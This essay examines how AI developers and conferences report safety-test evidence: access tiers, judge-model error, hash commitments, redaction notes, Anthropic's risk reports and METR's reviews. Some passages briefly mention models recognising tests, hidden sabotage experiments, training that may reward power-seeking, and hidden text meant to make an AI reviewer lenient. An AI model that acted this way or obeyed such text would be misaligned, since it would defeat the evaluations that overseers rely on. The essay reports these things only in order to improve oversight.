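Tier 1 is the default. When evidence is in Tier 3, authors must limit their claim to what the evidence others can examine supports, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling". A developer could write that it found nothing alarming in its private tests, but could not use those tests to conclude that the model is below a threshold or fit for release. A paper whose main empirical result rests on Tier 3 evidence would not be suitable for the conference as an empirical safety paper. California's rule on summaries is far more lenient.

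The authors record their answers in a *claim inventory*. Each entry gives one safety claim, its scope, the evidence needed to judge it, the tier requested and any uncertainty from limited access, later changes to the model or differences between the test and real use. Making the list is useful in itself because it separates claims that anyone can check from claims that no outsider can, which a long system card can mix together. The authors estimate that an inventory could take several hours, but confirming that a paper has no such claims and needs no inventory would take only a few minutes.

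Each entry needs a *scope statement* with four parts:

- which version of the model the authors tested, for example the launch candidate or a version with its refusals relaxed;
- where they tested it, offline or in live use;
- which surrounding components were active, such as monitoring, filters or human escalation;
- what uncertainty remains, including errors by a judge model (a language model that grades the answers) and the chance that the tested model recognized the test.

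If the scope statement is missing or vague, the claim counts as "scope-limited" even when all its evidence is public.

In an inventory, for example, OpenAI could not cite METR's review as confirmation of its claim that GPT-5.6 does not reach the High threshold for self-improvement, because METR's conclusion concerned only the Critical threshold. OpenAI would have to publish enough for others to rerun the tests, ask a reviewer about the High threshold, or soften the claim.

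### Three claims about an invented model

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a made-up paper on a model called Frontier-7B, which its developer trained to refuse dangerous requests in line with a written constitution. If "7B" means seven billion parameters, the model probably falls below the computing threshold, but the paper reports a weapons test, which brings it into scope.

Claim C1 is that the model does not exceed a threshold for medium help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on 2,400 private prompts. It goes in Tier 2, where the confidential reviewers receive the prompts, the scoring rules, the score on each prompt and the reasons for the threshold. They find the claim adequately supported, with three caveats. The developer tested the model without scaffolding, so the result does not cover its use as an agent. Nobody checked whether the model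 behaved differently because it recognized the test. The judge model disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8 percent of a 200-prompt sample, and the developer left this error out of its threshold calculation.

The judge's errors could have a large effect, although the public summary describes these gaps as minor. The judge and the human graders disagreed on 16 of the 200 cases in the sample, or 8 percent. The usual 95 percent interval is 0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 200), or roughly 4 to 12 percent. If the sample resembles the full set and the human graders are right, the judge gave about 192 wrong verdicts on the 2,400 prompts, with a plausible range of 100 to 280.

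The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose the judge flagged 240 answers, or 10 percent, as dangerous. If all 192 errors were dangerous answers that it missed, the true total is 432, or 18 percent. If they were all false alarms, the true total is 48, or 2 percent. With a threshold of 15 percent, the model would fail in the first case and pass in the second, although the disagreement rate is 8 percent in both.

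For this reason, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses two rates. In this example, q₁ is the share of dangerous answers that the judge flags, and q₀ is the share of harmless answers that it clears. If p is the share of all answers it flags, the corrected estimate is (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If every error is a missed danger, the 200-prompt sample would contain about 36 dangerous answers, of which the judge caught 20. That makes q₁ about 0.56 and q₀ equal to 1, and the formula gives 18 percent. The method of Lee and colleagues also accounts for the uncertainty from the small sample, giving an interval of about 12 to 24 percent. An interval based on the raw score alone would run from about 9 to 11 percent and miss the true value. Adding thousands of test prompts would hardly narrow the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty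 comes from having only 36 human-graded dangerous answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting both rates with their intervals, the size and design of the human-graded sample, and the sources of randomness that each interval covers. A developer can publish all of this without revealing any prompts, so C1's sensitivity does not justify leaving it out.

The example has other unresolved problems. The scope statement for C1 describes the judge's error rate as "not estimated", though the reviewers cite an estimate and the confidential package contains scores from a human-graded sample. The developer also tested a version with its refusals relaxed. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which credits refusal training for the low result. The reasons for the threshold are in the confidential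 package, so the public cannot judge whether the threshold was sensible. The example does not explain why publishing those reasons would be dangerous.

Claim C2 concerns a public set of prompts and goes in Tier 1. It says that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71 to 94 percent, but this is a rise of 23 percentage points. The word should presumably be "increases", which anyone with access to the model and the prompts could check. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 19.4 to 26.7 points, but it may be too narrow if a judge model counted the refusals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against assuming that a judge is equally accurate on two models, and the training could have changed how the model phrases a refusal.

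Claim C3 is that 90 days of monitoring in real use suggested no escalation of incidents. Nobody outside sees the monitoring records, so the claim goes in Tier 3 and is presented as context, not as a justification for release. A claim that the monitoring proved the model safe to deploy would have to be withdrawn unless someone outside could examine the records.

### Hard cases

Some trade secrets are also relevant to risk. Suppose a developer finds a training method that halves its costs but also makes the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. Competitors would want the method, and anyone judging the model's safety needs to know about it. Vishwarupe and colleagues do not list trade secrets among the risks that take evidence out of Tier 1, but elsewhere they allow "proprietary but non-hazardous" testing pipelines into Tier 2, with a lighter review by one expert. Read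 strictly, the list would force the developer to publish the method or weaken its claim, while a looser reading would let authors gate almost anything by calling it proprietary.

Anthropic's policy handles this case better. Commercial value can justify cutting a passage from the public risk report, but not from the gated version that outside reviewers receive in a full external review. The company may cut from that version only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. The reviewers then state publicly whether they accept the reasons for the redactions and whether the missing passages bear on any disagreement they have with the report.

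The policy requires this review if the report covers a model that Anthropic believes could automate AI research and the redactions are so important that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusion. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are that important. At least 200 employees see the full report and could object. If either condition is not met, a full review is optional unless the Trust asks for one.

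Sorting evidence item by item also fails when harmless items are dangerous together. Thirty questions about laboratory technique might each come from a textbook but amount to a procedure when put in the right order. To address one version of this problem, the Frontier Model Forum would tell trusted networks that a model has an exploitable weakness, provided the report leaves out which model and which method. This works only if nobody publishes the missing details elsewhere. A system card that names the model and a conference paper that describes the attack could each look acceptable alone but supply those details together.

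Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence claim by claim and don't check whether claims that are harmless separately could be dangerous together. Navaie would have a committee consider a threat model for every restriction, but the committee meets only when someone proposes a restriction, so it might never see a set of items that each looked harmless. A developer should therefore have an expert in the relevant field read the whole public bundle, along with its earlier releases, before publication. Developers could easily abuse concerns about combinations to restrict evidence, because nearly any fact is dangerous alongside some other fact. A developer that restricts evidence for this reason should tell its reviewers which combination it has in mind.

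Authors may also choose a tier to avoid scrutiny. They can exaggerate the danger of ordinary prompts to avoid publishing them, or claim that confidential review is impossible when it would only be awkward. Vishwarupe and colleagues let reviewers challenge the choice. Ordinary reviewers check that the tier fits the wording of the claim, so authors cannot claim in Tier 3 that a model is below a threshold. A confidential panel checks that Tier 2 evidence is sensitive. Penalties range from a request for revision to rejection without further review, which is the penalty for claiming Tier 2 in bad faith. The panel would not exist in the first year, so ordinary reviewers would have to judge the authors' reasons without seeing the evidence.

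Authors could also try to avoid the rule by drawing no conclusion from their results. They might report that a model scored 3 percent on a weapons test and leave journalists to call the model safe. The proposal is ambiguous about whether the rule would still apply. Its definition exempts purely descriptive numbers, but its rule on dangerous capabilities covers any paper that reports such a test. If the exemption takes precedence, authors could escape the rule through careful wording.

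Navaie proposes a code with more detailed defenses against the misuse of labels. It uses four levels: public, public with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. To restrict anything, a committee must complete a template that covers the threat model, the likelihood and size of the harm, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, the level chosen, and a date or condition for reconsidering. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log names the members who signed and the categories of material they held back. Anyone may appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members must be new. A lottery picks some major safety claims for independent checking, so authors cannot steer the checkers away from weak ones.

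The date for reconsidering a restriction is the most valuable addition, because the three-tier scheme has no expiry date and a restriction could remain after the reason for it has gone. But Navaie's levels don't cover evidence that no outsider will ever see, which developers will certainly have. The committee also includes the study's principal investigator, who has an interest in the outcome. Navaie has tested only the scoring system for research papers, on eight papers, and not the committee procedure.

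### Objections and present status

Critics could say that strict standards would drive companies away from peer review and toward their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies already combine public reports, redactions and disclosure to trusted outsiders, so under the scheme they would only have to put existing practice into a standard form or make narrower claims. They also argue that if a company cannot show its evidence even to a confidential panel, readers learn something about the claim. These are fair points, but companies would still have an incentive to publish elsewhere. Navaie notes that a developer takes on an extra burden if it adopts strict standards while its competitors do not. A conference can spread that burden across everyone who wants to publish there, but it cannot impose it on companies that stay away.

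A related objection is that the large laboratories do not need a conference's approval, since governments read their reports anyway. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that laboratories still submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks, and that regulators recognize the difference. This is true of much research on safety methods, but developers usually use a system card or risk report to announce that a particular model is safe to release. The proposal's own example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, whose public risk report had redacted sections. Anthropic published that evidence itself, so a NeurIPS rule would not have applied. The scheme would have more effect if regulators or auditors adopted the claim inventory for system cards, though a developer can adopt it without waiting for them.

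The scheme is only a proposal. It would begin by adding the inventory and five questions to the form that NeurIPS authors already complete. A trial of confidential review, limited to five papers, would follow in the second year, and public labels and penalties would follow in the third. The NeurIPS *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announces an experimental track for 2026, for studies of whether published results hold up. Researchers who submit to that track still depend on whatever the original authors chose to release.

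## Building a public bundle that can be checked

A developer that keeps its test questions and logs private can still publish enough for outsiders to check parts of its claims. Outsiders can run the scoring code on harmless questions, confirm which version of the model the developer tested, and see where it cut a passage and why. The developer has to prepare much of this before the tests, because it cannot later publish settings it did not record at the time.

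### Tying each claim to its evidence

Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes a strict way to connect claims with evidence at computing conferences, where reviewers usually read a polished paper first and look at the code only if they have time. Chen would have authors submit the code, data, settings and experiment scripts together with a short "claim manifest". The manifest states each claim in one plain sentence and lists the script that produces the evidence, the measure, the rival methods for comparison and whether the measure should rise or fall. It also lists known limitations. An AI system controlled by the conference then runs the scripts and matches every claim with their output, a link Chen calls the claim-evidence contract.

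Chen's example is a made-up program that schedules network traffic. The first claim is that it shortens the longest delays when traffic comes in bursts. The script runs with five random seeds (different starting points for the random parts of the program), but only on synthetic traffic, so the system marks the claim "scoped". The second claim, that the program keeps up its speed when the network loses data, is "partial" because the script used only three seeds and one rival method failed at the highest loss rate. The third claim, that the program works in real 5G networks, is "unsupported" because it has no script. In an ordinary paper, all three might appear side by side in the abstract.

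The system also keeps a log of commands, software versions, hardware, seeds and failed runs. It records any repairs it makes to the code, and code that runs only after heavy repair gets a lower status. If a program should give the same output every time, the rerun may have to match exactly. When results vary by chance, as they do in most tests of language models, Chen prefers confidence intervals and agreed tolerances.

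Chen has not built the system, so nobody knows whether it would catch more errors than ordinary review. Chen acknowledges that submitted code might detect the review and behave differently, and that hidden text might instruct the AI reviewer to be generous. But a developer can write a claim manifest without an AI reviewer. Chen would also let people keep sensitive data unpublished, provided somebody can examine it under controlled access.

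An entry for a danger test might look like this. The company and its model are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model completes fewer than 4 of 10 private hacking tasks, the company's limit for release without extra safeguards |
| Version | Build number and date; refusals relaxed; no outside filters |
| Script and settings | Public scoring script with its version number; tools, time limit and attempts per task |
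| Result | 2 of 10, from one run |
| Log | Gated; fingerprint published |
| Substitute tasks | Ten harmless tasks, published in full; the model completed 6 |
| Cuts | Ten task descriptions, about 30 pages; reason: misuse |
| Caveats | Few tasks; no human comparison |

Readers can easily see from the entry how weak the result is. The model completed two of the ten tasks, which is below the limit of four. But if the tasks represent a larger class of attacks, the 95 percent interval for the model's success rate on that class runs from about 6 to 51 percent (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Because that range includes the 40 percent limit, the company cannot say with any confidence that the model is below the limit for attacks of this kind.

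The substitute tasks let outsiders test the procedure. They are useful only if the people who wrote the private tasks also wrote these, in the same format and at about the same difficulty, and if the same script scores both sets. An outsider who gets about 6 of 10, matching the company's score, has good reason to think that the script and settings work as described. If the outsider gets 9, the company probably failed to draw out the model's full ability, and its private score is doubtful too. Even if the public scores match exactly, only a reviewer who has seen the private tasks can confirm the private score. The company also needs to replace the public tasks periodically, since later models may learn them in training.

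### The STREAM checklist

Developers can use the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) to decide what to report about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It includes a checklist, a three-page template and model answers. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society while developing it. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not trials that measure how much a model helps real people.

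| Heading | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns; what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions; how the authors made and checked the grading criteria; who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; methods used to get the model's best performance |
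| Model performance | Typical or maximum scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human test-takers were and how they scored, or why there were none and what replaces them |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would disprove it; predictions; time allowed for studying results before release; notable disagreements |

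The first and last headings go furthest beyond current practice. A developer that followed STREAM would have to say what score it would consider alarming, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss, and how long its staff had to think about the results before release. Disclosing that time would be embarrassing but not dangerous, and readers can learn a lot from it because McCaslin and colleagues describe teams working under intense time pressure.

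If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), which compares STREAM with three model reports from spring 2025, notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes. The extra effort may therefore be small, since these developers would mainly have to add the statement.

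STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a company could answer every item even if its test was badly designed. The summary checklist also requires less detail about automatic grading than about human grading. A developer with human graders must state how often they agreed, but one that uses a judge model must state only whether it compared the judge with other graders. In the Frontier-7B example, the developer could have answered "yes" and left out the 8 percent disagreement.

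Replication may still be impossible after all this, because some tests use private questions, private software or a model version that the public never gets. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this. They think the checklist could be extended fairly easily to hacking and AI self-improvement.

### Marking cuts

A useful redaction note states where text was cut, how much and why. For example, "We removed two paragraphs here (about 180 words) for security reasons. They describe how staff can pause the monitoring system. An outside reviewer has read them." Readers can then tell that the report discusses the weakness, how much text is missing and whether anyone independent has seen it. Section numbers should stay the same after the cut so that people with different versions can refer to the same passage.

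In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to disclose every cut in the public version of a risk report and to try to give a brief reason, which it warns will often be "very high-level". The policy does not mention the length of the cuts. In the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, one entry reads only "[Appendix redacted]", which shows where the appendix was but not its subject or length.

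The reason given for a cut can be wrong as well as vague. In Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, footnotes gave intellectual property as the reason for four of the five cuts and public safety as the reason for the other. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly accepted these labels, with two small corrections that only someone with the full text could make. The reviewers, who had read the missing text, noted that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and they would have added "operational security" to the public safety label.

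Notes on individual cuts do not cover evidence that never entered the document. METR partly addresses this in its study of four AI companies by stating that nothing else redacted was important to its conclusions. Such a statement has some value because it comes from an outsider, whereas readers have only a developer's word when it says the same about its own report.

### Hash commitments

A developer can also use a hash function to prove that a private file has not changed since a certain date. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one.

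Suppose the invented company wants to fix its pass mark before the hacking test but hide it from the staff who run the test, so that they cannot aim for it. The simplest method works as follows.

1. The company writes the pass mark, 4, in a file that contains nothing else, not even a line break.
2. It runs the file through SHA-256, a widely used hash function. The fingerprint has 64 characters and begins 4b227777d4dd1fc6.
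3. It publishes the fingerprint before the test.
4. After the test it publishes the file. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare.

If the company now claimed that the pass mark had been 5, the file's fingerprint would begin with ef2d127de37b942b, which would reveal the change. Cryptographers consider it infeasible to find a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

But this version does not keep the mark secret. With ten tasks there are only eleven possible marks, from 0 to 10, so an employee can quickly compute all eleven fingerprints and see which one matches. The same attack works on multiple-choice answers, yes-or-no verdicts and any other file whose contents someone could guess.

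The company can prevent this by putting a salt, a long random string, in front of the file before computing the fingerprint. It keeps the salt secret until it publishes the file, then publishes both together. With a salt of 128 random bits, the employee would have to try up to 2^128 strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38, for each possible mark. At a trillion attempts a second, that would take around 10^19 years. Every file needs its own salt, because if two files shared one, revealing it with the first would make the second guessable again.

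A fingerprint doesn't show that a file's contents are true, since a table of invented scores has as valid a fingerprint as a table of real ones. The company could also commit secretly to several pass marks and later reveal only the convenient one, so it should number its commitments, publish them in a single list and explain any that it never reveals. The date of a commitment is only as reliable as the record of it, so outsiders should keep their own copies of the list.

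Commitments suit evidence that is dangerous for a limited time. If a company's model finds a flaw in somebody else's software, the company cannot describe the flaw until the maintainers have fixed it, but it can publish the fingerprint of its report at once and the full report after the fix. Readers can then confirm that the company had exactly this text on the earlier date. They still need confirmation from the maintainers, or their own tests, to know whether the flaw was real.

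Fingerprints are also useful for evidence that stays gated. A reviewer can compute the fingerprint of the file it received and check it against the public one, so everybody knows which version the reviewer read. Keeping track of versions is a problem in practice. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, from February 11 and March 3, and had to explain the differences in an appendix.

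### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented case of one text issued in different versions for different readers. The current policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The public gets a redacted version, outside reviewers get a nearly complete one, and most employees get one with minimal cuts. In a full external review, Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

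An outside review is compulsory if a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, calls that level of capability "a very high bar". The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require an outside review, public or private, of all or part of any report, but it did not for the August 2026 report. Most of what outsiders know about the redactions comes from reviews that Anthropic arranged voluntarily.

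The practice began with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic (2025) gave to an internal team and METR to review. METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions "justified on balance". For Opus 4.6, METR judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk, though it thought part of one passage could have been public. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

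Anthropic's answers to METR's questions mattered more than the five marked cuts. METR had objected that the report did not adequately explain how far the model's training tasks rewarded power-seeking. It downgraded the objection from significant to minor after Anthropic described its automated scan of those tasks in more detail. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks. Separately, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on hidden sabotage had flaws in its method, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. None of this was in the report, and METR did not review whether it should have been. Someone who studied only the marked cuts would have concluded that the public was missing almost nothing.

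The same thing happened with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the first under the new version of the policy. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. That section had no redactions, but it depended heavily on unpublished evidence, above all a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The employees had to say whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so employees who thought the chance was 1 percent and those who thought it was 49 percent would have given the same answer.

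Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants" believed the model met the threshold, after following up with five employees who had first given a different answer. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It called the sentence inaccurate and offered a correct version, in which fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not answer. METR then wrote a second review, assuming that Anthropic would fix the text.

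METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and the model's months in public use. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. The questionnaire would not help an attacker, so Anthropic could have published it with the number of people who gave each answer before and after the follow-up. Readers would then have found the main weaknesses themselves.

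*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes an unusual review of the August report. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, and argued that a less detailed version could have been public. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but left the incident out.

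A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer of a report about itself and related models, so its praise deserves little weight. Its objection about the incident is more credible, because it went against the company's interest and Anthropic accepted it. An outside reviewer with the full text could settle whether the incident changes the conclusion.

The August report also disclosed a failure that no redaction note in February could have revealed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The February report did not cover these platforms as a source of risk. METR had reviewed only the section on automated research, so it could hardly have found the gap. Anthropic later searched the exchanges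 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low".

Those ratings are hard to check. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also raised its current rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because it was more uncertain after recent incidents. That may be sensible caution, but as thezvi points out, there seems to be no strict definition of the difference between the two ratings, so an outsider could read every page and still not know which is right.

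Version 3.3 of the policy, from May, also revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic states in the August report that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. A claim that a model is "below the threshold" therefore needs to include the versions of both the policy and the model.

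Despite these faults, Anthropic chose to disclose the filter failure, the internal criticism and the corrected rating. thezvi was skeptical of the reports at first but came to value them because they contain a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to reveal. A company that publishes less gives reviewers fewer mistakes to find, so a short, clean report is not in itself a sign of better conduct.

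### How much developers publish

Public documentation is thin across the industry. Developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index measures how much companies disclose, and a company can disclose a great deal that nobody can verify. In Chaudhury's count of claims, which comes closer to measuring verifiability, only about one claim in five could be verified directly from the released material. The two figures measure different things and cover different sets of documents, so they do not show a trend.

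### Signs of a weak bundle

*A score is published without its method.* OpenAI's report on the o3 model included a version of ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, with open-ended questions in place of multiple-choice ones to make it harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot follow such changes unless the developer documents them well. A reader who compared the new score with older ones would be comparing results from two different tests. A phrase such as "above human average" is similarly uninformative if the developer does not say who the humans were, because undergraduates and virologists would set very different standards.

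Unmarked cuts are hard to spot, but they leave traces. A report may base a firm conclusion on "internal testing" without giving the number of tests, a file or a reviewer's name. It may also describe twelve tests in its methods section but give results for only nine. A reader can ask the developer for the other three results, and a refusal with a reason is more informative than no reply.

*The tested version has no identifier.* A product name is not enough, since GPT-5.6 covers three models and METR also received a variant with fewer restrictions. The variant matters because a low danger score could come from a model that lacks the ability or from safeguards that a clever user will later get around. The documents need version numbers as well. Anthropic corrected a passage in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview three days after publication, to make clear that its testers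 had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A dated list of changes at the front of the document records the correction, so readers who relied on the original wording can see that it was too strong.

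## Releasing a paper's data and code in tiers

A developer can put a system card on its own website as soon as the card is ready, but a research paper usually goes through months of peer review first. During that time, a few anonymous reviewers may see code and data that nobody else outside the team can see. Conferences and journals have rules about who gets this material and when the public gets it, though they do not always enforce them.

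### From submission to publication

The NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets track is for papers that contribute a test, a dataset or a testing tool. NeurIPS (2026) required authors on this track to submit the paper, data and code in final form by May 6. Reviewers started work in late May, authors received the reviews on July 22 and discussed them with the reviewers until August 3, and decisions followed on September 24. During those four and a half months, only the reviewers and the area chairs, who oversee them, needed access to the data. If a paper was accepted, its authors then had to make the data public by the deadline for the final version, or NeurIPS could remove the paper.

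The hosting site partly determines whether data can stay private during review. Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle offer private preview links, so only people with the link can open the dataset. NeurIPS requires datasets on two other recommended sites, Hugging Face and OpenML, to be public from the day of submission.

NeurIPS's rules for code depend on the kind of paper. In the main track, it strongly encourages authors to submit anonymized code for their main experimental results, and reviewers must keep that code confidential. In the Evaluations & Datasets track, it requires code if the main contribution is a reusable tool. Other authors in this track may leave code out if they explain why, and the reviewers then decide whether they can judge the claims without it. Reviewers in this track may not use language models at all, partly because authors share their submissions in confidence.

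NeurIPS lets a dataset stay behind a gate after publication only in exceptional cases. The restriction must serve the public good, as with sensitive medical data. Access must also be open to a large section of the public, with requests answered quickly and upkeep guaranteed for many years. NeurIPS gives the example of PhysioNet, a medical repository that admits anyone who learns how to handle data about human subjects and agrees to its rules. Authors who use a gate for other reasons risk rejection without review. Authors may keep some test questions private, but the public part of the dataset must be the paper's main contribution.

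These conditions rule out trade secrets as a reason to restrict access, which is sensible for a scientific conference. They also make it hard to publish a paper whose main contribution is a set of dangerous biology questions, since those would be too risky to give to everyone who completes a short course. The confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose could review such a paper, but it does not exist yet.

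### How an access request can reveal a name

Review at NeurIPS is normally double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. A gate can reveal either side's identity. For example, the request form for the weights of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's biology model, requires a full name, an employer, a country and an organizational email address, and each file the company sends out contains an identifier tied to that request. If a paper's authors used a gate like this for an unpublished dataset, a reviewer who requested access during the review period would reveal their identity to them.

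NeurIPS suggests two ways to give reviewers access to restricted data without identifying them. Authors can send a private preview link, or create one account with access to the data and send all the reviewers the same login in a private message on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews. A reviewer who cannot open the data may ask for access there without giving a name. A shared login protects the reviewers, but it can't show which of them leaked a file. Authors with very sensitive data may therefore have to choose between keeping reviewers anonymous and being able to trace a leak.

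A gate on a university's platform reveals where the authors work. In such cases NeurIPS allows single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are but not the reverse. Otherwise authors should open an anonymous account, perhaps under the project's name, and check that the dataset's description does not identify them. Evidence about an unreleased commercial model would be hard to anonymize this way, because few companies could have produced it.

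### The OpenReview leak

Even a well-designed gate cannot protect reviewers if the review platform exposes their names. This happened in November 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, which published a detailed account (ICLR, 2025).

On November 27, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but by then people had copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45 percent of the conference, and were sharing them online. The next morning, ICLR found that someone had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. People who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR also received reports that people had known of the bug since November 11, so the harassment and bribe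 offers may have begun more than two weeks before ICLR learned of the bug.

ICLR froze the discussions, gave every paper a new area chair, and returned all reviews and scores to their state at the start of the discussion period. This undid any changes made under pressure, but also those made because an author had given a good answer. The new area chairs had to take the authors' replies into account. Finding new reviewers for every paper would have been cleaner, but ICLR judged the extra work unreasonable. It banned the person who had spread the names and began rejecting papers by people who had tried to collude.

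Other conferences on the same platform suffered much less. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) says nearly all of ARR's reviews were already final, so the leak could have influenced only a few late ones. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which ARR serves, says it threatened multi-year bans for anyone who used the leaked names.

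ICLR's account concerns names and does not mention stolen code or data. But reviewers of a paper with gated evidence may hold confidential files, and a rival or thief could use a list of their names to decide whom to approach. Authors should assume that such a list could leak during the review. They should keep material that would be dangerous if it leaked on a separate system, where they can close access without waiting for the conference.

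### Artifact badges

Many computing conferences check code and data in a second review after deciding to accept a paper. SPLASH's *Call for Artifacts*, for example, invites authors to submit artifacts once their paper is accepted or needs only minor revision. An *artifact* is any digital object that the authors made for the study or that the study produced, such as a program, a dataset or a log. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many conferences, defines badges that appear on papers whose artifacts pass this review.

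sysartifacts' *Badges* gives the current wording for three of them. The fourth, Results Replicated, follows from ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), an earlier version of the policy in which "reproduced" and "replicated" had the opposite meanings. ACM later swapped the two words to match the rest of science, so readers of older documents need to check which meaning applies.

| Badge | What it means | Must the material be public? |
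|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors placed relevant material in a permanent public archive | Yes |
| Artifacts Evaluated | Reviewers found the material documented, relevant, complete and able to run | No |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' material | No |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' material | No |

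A paper can earn any of these badges without the others. "Available" means only that readers can download something, which could be as little as the numbers behind a chart. Reviewers have run the material behind an "Evaluated" badge, but the public may never see it. Only the last two badges confirm the paper's results, and for those the new results need only agree with the old ones within a tolerance that is normal for the kind of experiment.

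ACM lets authors leave proprietary material out of the package if they explain how to obtain it, but they should include substitute data so that reviewers can see the analysis run. cTuning, which hosts the reviewing guide for the 2024 MICRO conference on computer architecture, repeats this rule. Reviewers can use such data, like the substitute tasks in a public bundle, to test the script but not to check the private result.

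CC 2022, a conference on compilers, let authors give reviewers remote access to a machine with the proprietary software already installed, so reviewers could run the program without receiving a copy. Reviewers still had to trust that the authors had installed the version described in the paper, and logging in from a university network could have revealed who they were. An AI developer could use the same arrangement to let a reviewer rerun a private test, ideally on a machine the developer doesn't control.

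### AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*

A peer reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper asked for the code and did not get it. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs built AlphaFold 3 to predict the shapes of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them, including DNA and possible drugs. *Nature* published the paper on May 8, 2024, without the code, an installable program or the weights. Readers got pseudocode, which describes a program step by step but does not run, and a website for non-commercial predictions.

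In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that outsiders could not test the paper's claims. The website allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predictions for such molecules were among the paper's central claims. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and nobody could be sure that the result matched the original. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code.

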